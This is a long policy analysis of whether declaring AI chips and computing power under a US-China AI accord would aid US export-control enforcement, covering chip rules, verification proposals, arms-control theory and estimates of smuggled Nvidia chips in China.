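# Would declaring AI chips and computing power under an AI accord help the United States enforce its export controls against China?

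## What do the US chip controls forbid, and what would an AI accord ask states to declare?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on licenses and pursues violators. A restricted chip is one that the rules bar from export to China without a license. Chinese firms have still obtained many restricted chips, often smuggled through buyers in third countries. Outsiders can only estimate how many.

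Researchers have separately studied how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Such schemes usually start with each state declaring its AI chips, its data centers, or the largest computing jobs it runs on them. An honest Chinese declaration would reach the US government, which also enforces the export controls, and American officials might learn from it which controls work and how chips got past the others. How much they could learn depends on what the controls forbid and what a state would have to declare.

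### Limits on the chips

The older controls targeted specific buyers. The first Trump administration put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive many US goods. In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts this history. Without something like the foreign direct product rule, US law would have little authority over AI chips, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's best ones and many never pass through the United States. BIS now has a version of the rule for advanced computing chips that applies to destinations worldwide.

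In October 2022 BIS added product-based limits that applied to all of China. They covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, then the standard chips for training large models. The limits applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. So Nvidia slowed the data links, left the arithmetic mostly unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Both were legal and, for much AI work, nearly as good as the originals.

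BIS closed that gap in October 2023. The new test measured a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly the performance per unit of chip area, and the A800 and H800 failed it. Nvidia then designed the H20, with far less arithmetic power, to pass. The second Trump administration required a license for the H20 in the spring of 2025. In August, it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds.

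Total processing performance is also the usual basis for adding up different chips. It is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. An H20 scores about 2,370, so it counts as 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, and it takes between six and seven H20s to match one H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a similar ratio, describing the H20 as six times less powerful than the H200, a later chip with the H100's processing power and more memory. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. They understate the H20's usefulness for running a finished model, because that also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which the H20 has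 plenty of.

Because the rules have changed over time, the model name alone does not show whether a chip in a Chinese inventory was bought legally or smuggled. An A100 may have arrived lawfully before October 2022, an H800 before October 2023, and an H20 in several different periods.

### The January 2026 rule and what has shipped under it

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny any application to sell the H200 to China. President Trump announced a change of policy on December 8, 2025, and BIS published a rule on January 13, 2026 under which it judges applications case by case. The H200 is still restricted, since every sale needs a license, but it can now be sold to China lawfully.

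The conditions are long. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the main ones:

- The rule sets ceilings of 21,000 on total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory bandwidth. By McGuire's reckoning that admits chips 13 times more powerful than the old limits did.
- For each product, shipments to China may not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States.
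- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, that no military or intelligence body will use the chips, and that the buyer screens its own customers.
- BIS still presumes denial for data centers that Chinese firms own outside China.

Tang and Tran describe two more requirements. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff, and applicants must disclose who will use the chips remotely.

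McGuire would prefer to deny China all AI chips and considers the rule unenforceable. McGuire argues that Commerce has few ways to prove that an exporter's certification is false or that a buyer has stopped honoring it. Tang and Tran, who are less hostile to the rule, agree that its conditions are hard to audit once the chips are inside China. Washington therefore lacks information about licensed chips as well as smuggled ones, and it knows less about how the chips are used than where they came from.

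McGuire estimates that the cap allows around 1 million H200s, enough to raise the computing power that China installs in 2026 by 250% over what domestic chips alone would provide. Actual trade has been much slower, and the main obstacle was on the Chinese side. Washington cleared roughly ten companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that, according to a US trade official in July, very few had been delivered to China and Hong Kong. Sales then picked up for one quarter. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to October 25. On November 17 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it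 was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

Reuters had also reported, earlier in November, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even for this lawful trade, the public figures are far apart. The quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would come to $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed price of $30,000, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, which is roughly consistent with 10,000 each at several companies but leaves most of the Hong Kong stock unexplained. Nvidia may not have booked those chips as sales yet, or the 600,000 estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

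US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under BIS rules a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported to China, whatever Chinese customs officers decide. But a Chinese official might reasonably leave that chip out of a declaration.

### Memory, machines and rented computing

The chip limits have two companions that work differently.

One set of rules is meant to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. It covers the machines that print and etch circuits, including the most advanced lithography tools, for which Washington negotiated parallel restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands. Since December 2024 it has also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. The rules have gaps. In September 2025, for example, the Congressional Research Service noted that Changxin Memory Technologies, a leader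 of the Chinese effort to make such memory, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment. The output of Chinese factories shows how well these rules work, so a declaration would be relevant to them only if it included Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend line.

The other set concerns remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time on restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia and no chip crosses the Chinese border. For years the rules mostly did not cover this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports to most of the world, partly to address remote access, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A replacement arrived only last month. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to keep firms from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing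 restrictions, and stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the text. Congress is considering its own law.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new control, a seller needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100-equivalents (at 15,800 each), which is a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centers count together. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license. The same rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips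 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters, and finally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese firms, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

Chips that a Chinese firm rents abroad would not appear in a declaration of the chips located in China. They might appear in one covering the chips that Chinese firms own or use, depending on how negotiators wrote it.

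### What a state would declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divides verification of an AI agreement into two tasks. First, inspectors must confirm that declared large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, follows the rules. To do this, they check that the developer built its models the way it claims and that the test results are genuine. Second, they must confirm that no large-scale computing goes undeclared, so every known data center has to account for its work and nobody may keep a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

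These tasks would rely on two kinds of declaration. An ownership declaration states which AI chips or data centers a party has, and possibly where they are. It can be as coarse as a national total in H100-equivalents, or as detailed as a count for each chip model, a list of sites with addresses and power capacity, or a register of serial numbers. A use declaration states what the chips were used for. For a training run, it might give the amount of computation, the dates, the data center and the results of safety tests. Parties would not want to report every small job, so an accord would need a threshold. It could follow the one in the Diffusion Rule, which controlled the export of certain AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

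A small calculation shows how the two statements lock together. Suppose a state declares a data center with 10,000 H100s. At the 16-bit precision common in training, each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. In 90 days the data center can do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the state declares a single training run of 10²⁵ operations in those 90 days, two-thirds of the data center's capacity is unexplained. That capacity may have been idle or used to answer customers' questions, and the inspectors can now ask for evidence. If the state had declared the run but not the data center, they would have had no total to compare it with. The same data center would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors can also use the declared hardware to estimate how long a forbidden run would take.

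Declarations come before checking because they make an undeclared site a breach in itself. A satellite photograph of a large building with its own substation and rows of cooling units would not prove a breach on its own, since an accord would hardly forbid owning a data center. But if the building were missing from a declared list, the other side could raise the omission without first proving what went on inside. A list also saves inspectors effort, because they can sample the declared sites and leave the wider search to intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count those agencies' work among six layers of verification. The other five are security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programs and staff interviews.

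Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect the methods that rely on people to be ready first, and think states could get around the technical ones until much more research is done. They use "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps the contents confidential. A state might therefore hand over a sealed record that a trusted device can check but no foreign official ever reads. Unlike a spreadsheet of addresses, such a record would not show US officials where the chips are.

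Two features of these proposals matter for export enforcement. First, none of the basic declarations needs provenance, the record of where a chip was made, who bought it and how it reached its present owner. A limit on training runs works the same whether the chips were exported under license or smuggled. Provenance would help the accord itself only in the search for hidden chips, where one method is to compare the number produced and sold with the number declared. Second, an accord aimed at thousands of chips running for months could leave out many clusters of several hundred. Those clusters matter to BIS, whose new remote-access threshold is about 760 H100s.

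Baker and colleagues link verification to looser export controls, rather than to the stricter enforcement that would worry Beijing. They suggest that if the United States could reliably check how buyers use exported chips, it could serve its security aims without banning sales to whole countries, and American firms would earn more.

### Where the talks stand

No government has publicly proposed that the United States and China declare chips, data centers or training runs to each other, and the two countries have agreed to much less.

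Trump and Xi discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. On September 20, four days before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Greer's statement that those talks also excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although reopening those controls has been Beijing's most consistent demand. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. This is about as close as either government has come to the idea of declarations, and Bessent was describing a communication channel, not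 a treaty.

The Washington summit produced that channel and a regular dialogue on AI, which the two leaders agreed to call "super intelligence". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), a White House fact sheet set the next exchange for November and did not define an incident. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement that *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) called light on details. An incident alert tells the other side about an event after it has happened. It does not require a standing list of what either country owns, so it gives export enforcement officers almost no useful information.

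Some in Washington resist going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". A declaration regime with inspectors would be a large step toward such governance.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the same day the new remote-access rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The main AI result came out a day later, when Bessent said both men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted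 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and no one has announced a way to check it.

Chip controls have been kept out of the AI talks with Beijing, but they have figured in other bargaining. In July 2025 BIS lifted license requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, and the H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi. Any declarations would presumably be negotiated in the AI talks. If those talks continued to exclude chip controls, an accord could oblige China to list its chips with no provision on what American export officials may do with the list.

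## Why might Beijing see a compute declaration as help for US enforcers?

An accord that made China list its chips, and left American export officials free to use the list, would give Beijing a reason to stay out or to list fewer chips than it has. The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. China holds restricted chips that reached it in breach of US rules.
2. An accurate declaration would reveal them, or at least show that they exist and roughly how many there are.
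3. Washington could use that knowledge to stop more chips from arriving, or to punish the people who supply them.
4. What China would lose in this way is worth more to it than what it would gain from the accord.

A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the number of smuggled H100s at between 100,000 and 1 million.

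How much a declaration would reveal depends on its detail. A single national total would combine smuggled chips with lawful H20s and Chinese-made ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a much more detailed register, in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they hold and where, and update the entry at every sale. If American officials could read such a register, they could detect smuggling as it happened, because Nvidia chips would keep appearing in China without a matching licensed sale.

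Washington does use what it knows about smuggling routes to write rules. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), it added license requirements for five countries in last month's remote-access rule, citing a high risk of illegal diversion to China. Some American proposals would use declarations themselves to enforce export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tamper-evident cameras in data centers to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. That would expose smuggling, and anyone holding chips without authority would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. The cameras are part of a proposed export licensing scheme, not an accord with China, but a Chinese official could easily imagine one list of chips being used for both. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on monitoring compute under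 a US-China agreement, names export-control authorities among the bodies that would do much of the monitoring, so the people who read the data might also enforce the chip rules.

Washington could not take back chips already in Chinese data centers. The harm to China would come through its future supply and through the foreign firms that sell to it or service the chips it has. One American rule, General Prohibition 10, bars anyone who knows or has reason to know of a violation involving a controlled item from taking part in any transaction involving that item. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao explain that the rule has no geographic or time limit and applies to service providers as well as users. So if a declaration's contents got out, a foreign repair company might decide that the chips listed in it were too risky to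 service.

It is much less clear whether such losses would outweigh the gains. The United States would also make a declaration, so China would learn about a bigger program than its own. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. Daley argues that a state that expects to fall behind may welcome advance warning of its rival's large training runs, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage would have little reason to give it. By that reasoning, China stands to gain more than the United States. But the exchange would help US enforcers more than Chinese ones, because the United States has no known stock of AI chips smuggled out of China that an American declaration could help expose.

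### Inspection exposes more than compliance

This worry has a long history in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a state that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. They call the tension between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

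The first requirement can be written down. Suppose an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in a given period, and that success would improve the cheater's position by *G*. Monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability *τ*. The deal creates a surplus worth *S*, which the cheater forfeits if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

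[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

If *λ* = 0.1, *G* = 40, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, the cheater expects to gain 3 and lose 1 + 9*τ*, so monitoring deters cheating if it catches a little over one failed attempt in five. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful except compliance, the two states in their model could always find a deal by allowing more monitoring.

The second requirement limits how open the inspected state can be. The more it opens up, the better the other side's options for attack, subversion or a faster arms race become, and at some point using them is more attractive than the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if deterring cheating takes less openness than that.

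In Iraq after the Gulf War, inspectors who wanted to be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programs needed access to the presidential palaces, where he lived, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programs and guarding him. That access could also have helped the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

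Britain's reason for opposing inspections in the early 1930s might be closer to China's. The Admiralty reported that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerous level, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. A chip declaration could embarrass Beijing whether its stock was small or large. Washington would take a small stock as evidence that its controls work, and a large one as a reason to look for how chips are getting past them. Harithas predicts that China will conceal both its weaknesses and its strengths in computing, though this is an American analyst's reading of Chinese interests.

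### Enforcement does its damage in peacetime

In her later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman describes the danger of intrusive monitoring as revealing information that gives an adversary "an advantage in a future conflict". Export enforcement does not depend on a conflict and is already under way through license denials, prosecutions and new rules.

The theory partly allows for this. Coe and Vaynman include sanctions among the costly actions that a monitoring state might take, and they note that even voluntary reports can allow unintended inferences. But in their model, a state that exploits what it has learned gives up the deal, and that prospect helps to restrain it. Washington, by contrast, could prosecute a broker in Singapore and keep the accord. Unless the text forbade such use of the data, Beijing could not call the prosecution a violation. Enforcement also costs much less than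 a war or an arms race, so even modestly valuable information could be worth using.

China would have less at stake than Iraq did, because Saddam was protecting his regime and his life and China would be protecting only part of its chip supply. If a declaration helped Washington close the routes that carry a quarter of the smuggled chips, China would keep the chips it already had and lose a quarter of its future smuggled supply until the smugglers found other routes.

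Washington would also see China's loss as a gain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state rewards compliance with better terms, so Washington could in principle share some of that gain with China, for instance by licensing more chips, and leave both sides better off. For that to work, Beijing would have to believe that the better terms would last, and Washington's reversals over the H20 chip in 2025 give it reason to doubt that.

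Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the inspectors need to see. A chip declaration itself contains some of the secret. The other side can learn from a count of H100s how much computing China can do and how many of the chips China is unlikely to have bought lawfully. The count does not include the smugglers' names, which an accord could mostly do without. That leaves some room for what Daley calls filterability, a design that separates the answer about compliance from all other information in a way the inspected party can check.

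### Declaring the smuggled chips or leaving them out

If Beijing signed an accord and declared its chips honestly, it would reveal the smuggled ones. If it left those out, it would breach the accord, and the breach would look worse than it was. For example, a cluster of 5,000 smuggled H100s that only ran a shopping company's chatbot would look much like a secret training site if it were left off the declaration and then discovered. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but in Iraq that presumption turned out to be wrong.

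The United States could not just agree to ignore the smuggled chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier for a training run, 100,000 H100s working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. That number of chips is the low end of the range for China's smuggled stock, so a limit on training runs would mean little if the whole stock went undeclared. American negotiators would have good reason to insist on including it even if they had no interest in export enforcement.

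Checking the list would be hard because the usual method assumes that no chips went missing before monitoring began. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that verifiers could rule out hidden chips by showing that they would have detected any diversion at the factory, in transit, at the data center or at a site for destroying old hardware. But smuggled chips left the recorded supply chain before any accord existed, so verifiers could watch every factory and shipment from the day of signature and still not know how many chips had been diverted earlier.

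A rough calculation shows when omission would be tempting. Let *E* be China's loss from exposing the chips, *D* the additional cost of being caught in a breach, and *p* the chance of being caught. Discovery would expose the chips anyway, so omission has an expected cost of *p*(*D* + *E*), and it is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* < *E* / (*D* + *E*).

If being caught leaving chips off the list would harm China three times as much as exposing them, on top of the harm from the exposure itself, China would do better to omit them as long as the chance of discovery was below one in four. The better Washington's existing intelligence, the more likely it is to notice a gap in the list, and the less it would learn from an honest one. So China would have the strongest incentive to under-declare if Washington knew little.

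Beijing could declare a false national total even if it were trying to comply. It would have to collect the figures from companies, and a company that bought from smugglers may not want to tell its own government either. Chinese authorities have at times discouraged even lawful purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that they had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, with the strongest warnings for government and national security work.

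### Are ownership declarations harmless?

Baker and colleagues think ownership declarations are less sensitive than use declarations. A use declaration, as they describe it, would cover model weights and training code, which are an AI company's core property and which a rival could profit from directly. Facts about data centers are less directly useful. The abuse they consider is that an adversary might use the locations to choose military targets. They answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk, and that deterrence and physical shielding would reduce the risk.

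A defender of this view could add that large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so a list of addresses may reveal little, and that American courts and customs officers have no power inside China. Baker and colleagues say the technology they propose for protecting declarations of chip use could also protect declarations of ownership, if the parties wanted it. They hope that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace sweeping export bans, in which case China might get more chips by declaring than by smuggling.

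Their comparison is probably right about trade secrets, but their reassurances are about bombing, and shielding a building does not protect a supplier in Malaysia. The nuclear precedent also fits poorly. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so a list of bases did not help Washington work out how to cut off the supply of more, whereas China depends on American designers for Nvidia chips. For export enforcement, the order of sensitivity may even be reversed, because an inventory by model, site and serial number could start an investigation, while the date and size of a training run reveal little about who sold the hardware.

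Deterrence is the reassurance that applies best to a compute declaration. China can retaliate against trade measures, and its control of rare earth magnets has already won it concessions on chip design software. But it would be retaliating against arrests and license denials, which Washington makes anyway, and it would struggle to show which of them had started from a declaration.

Baker and colleagues remark that the known locations of computing clusters could inform enforcement actions, and they include export controls among the penalties for breaking an accord. They mean enforcement of the accord, but an American official who had the same locations could also use them to enforce US export law. Their argument about targeting would not reassure Beijing on that point.

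### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

The clearest Chinese reaction to chip monitoring came on July 31, 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's notice, which cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. The notice also claimed that American experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. With location tracking, the evidence of where a chip is comes from the chip itself. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor”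 concerns* (2025) connected the summons to a bill from Representative Bill Foster that would require tracking to prevent smuggling.

So Beijing objected to a tool that its American sponsors had designed to catch smugglers. But protecting smuggled chips is unlikely to have been the main motive, because the regulator cited the security of Chinese users' data and networks, and Nvidia had built the H20 for lawful sale in China. Notices telling firms to avoid the H20 followed within about two weeks, which suggests that Beijing may also have wanted to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. Tracking also differs importantly from a declaration, which Beijing would write itself. With tracking, a foreign company's hardware would do the reporting, possibly all the time.

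Chinese scholars have objected to disclosure on American terms. Yao and Li discuss a draft BIS rule, known from press leaks and withdrawn in March 2026, that would have sorted chip buyers worldwide by the size of their orders. Operators of medium-sized data centers would have had to disclose what the site was for, who rented it and the architecture of the models. Yao and Li call this "a largely one-way transparency requirement" and warn that American checks on servers and operating logs would turn foreign data centers into something like US enclaves. Their concern is mainly for Europe and Southeast Asia. Mutual declarations would make disclosure reciprocal but would not resolve the objection to American officials reading the logs.

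A second commentary, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), says that the requirement to route H200 chips through the United States for testing had raised Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. It adds that Beijing could see accepting the testing and the payments to Washington as recognizing American authority over supply-chain rules. It also describes China as willing to talk about AI safety, and the chip dispute as a test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. If so, Beijing might want the talks to cover chip controls before it declared anything.

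Officials are blunter about the controls. After the remote-access rule came out in November, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for American law applied abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported the Commerce Ministry's threat of countermeasures if Washington persisted. Because Beijing considers the controls illegitimate, it could in theory declare its chips without embarrassment. But it would still have a practical reason to protect its suppliers, many of whom work in countries that cooperate with the United States.

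None of these statements is about declaring chips under an AI accord. The same is true of the passages on AI from the September summit that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments. Chinese scholars have begun to write about verification directly. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. The official record shows that Beijing distrusts American tracking hardware and rejects the legal basis of the chip controls. One can infer from Beijing's interests, though the record does not show, that it would also resist a list it had drawn up itself, for fear of helping American enforcers.

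## How much does Washington already know about China's chips?

A Chinese declaration would help American enforcers only if it contained information they did not already have. Their intelligence is secret, but outside researchers have published estimates based on court papers, company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Those estimates are fairly precise for the chips China bought legally but very uncertain for the smuggled ones.

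### The smuggled stock

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's computing power at the median and more than half at the top of the range. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

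Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain outside China and reach a user inside China, so Epoch AI counted smuggled chips at both points.

Epoch AI's count of diverted chips starts from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then lowered the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it because investigators presumably miss most smuggling.

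The upward adjustment for undetected diversion matters far more. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions were real. If investigators have found 80% of all diversion, the true total is about 190,000. If they have found 25%, it is 600,000, and if they have found 10%, it is 1.5 million. This crude division gives figures close to Epoch AI's result for the diversion count, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. But nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% relies on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The group expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that offender's earlier shipments.

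The resale count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 dealers, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. For sales per dealer, it generally used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and it added an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer. The result is a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

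Epoch AI combined the two counts by averaging random draws from each. As a result, the bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either count. Averaging justifies a narrower range only if the errors in the two counts are independent, but both rely on some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably a little wider than the published range.

An earlier estimate, from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers only 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China that year at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, working cloud companies in third countries buy in bulk and pass on some of the chips. CNAS also searched three Chinese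 online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, well inside Epoch AI's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. ChinaTalk also counted each of the CNAS chips as a full H100, whereas Epoch AI converts the same chips to 103,000 H100-equivalents because it thinks many were older A100s.

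A single court case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment became public. Some chips also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong warehouses, so a chip that entered China in 2024 may no longer be there to declare.

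### The national total

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is part of a larger estimate of all the computing power China can use, wherever it is. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It has four components:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
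| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

China's lawful chip purchases are the best known because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Almost half of the computing power bought this way is in H20s. For Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk relied largely on company reports of units sold. Much of the uncertainty about those chips is over how many H100s a Huawei chip equals in computing power and whether it performs as advertised.

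Rented computing is the largest and least certain component. ChinaTalk added up known projects, most of them in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to account for those nobody has found. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. BIS could get that information from the providers without Beijing's cooperation.

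A companion article on ChinaTalk estimated how much computing Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two writers compared notes only after finishing, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only within an order of magnitude.

The count of lawful chips has firmer support, because ChinaTalk's figures for imported and Chinese-made chips add up to about 4.4 million, close to Harithas's estimate of 4.6 million. Most of these chips are H20s or comparatively weak Chinese models, so together they have the computing power of fewer than 1.4 million H100s. Washington would therefore learn little about China's computing capacity from a declaration that gave only the number of chips.

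Federal Reserve staff (2026) were also cautious when they compared AI clusters around the world. They treated the Chinese data as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

### Customs records and procurement notices

China's own trade statistics may already expose part of the smuggling. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

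Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap. Since last year, Malaysia has required permits for shipping AI chips of American origin, which gives smugglers a reason to mislabel servers leaving the country. They have less reason to lie when the servers arrive in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes such a case from October, in which the papers declared the servers as electric components. But two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit or different product codes, and a server may not contain AI chips.

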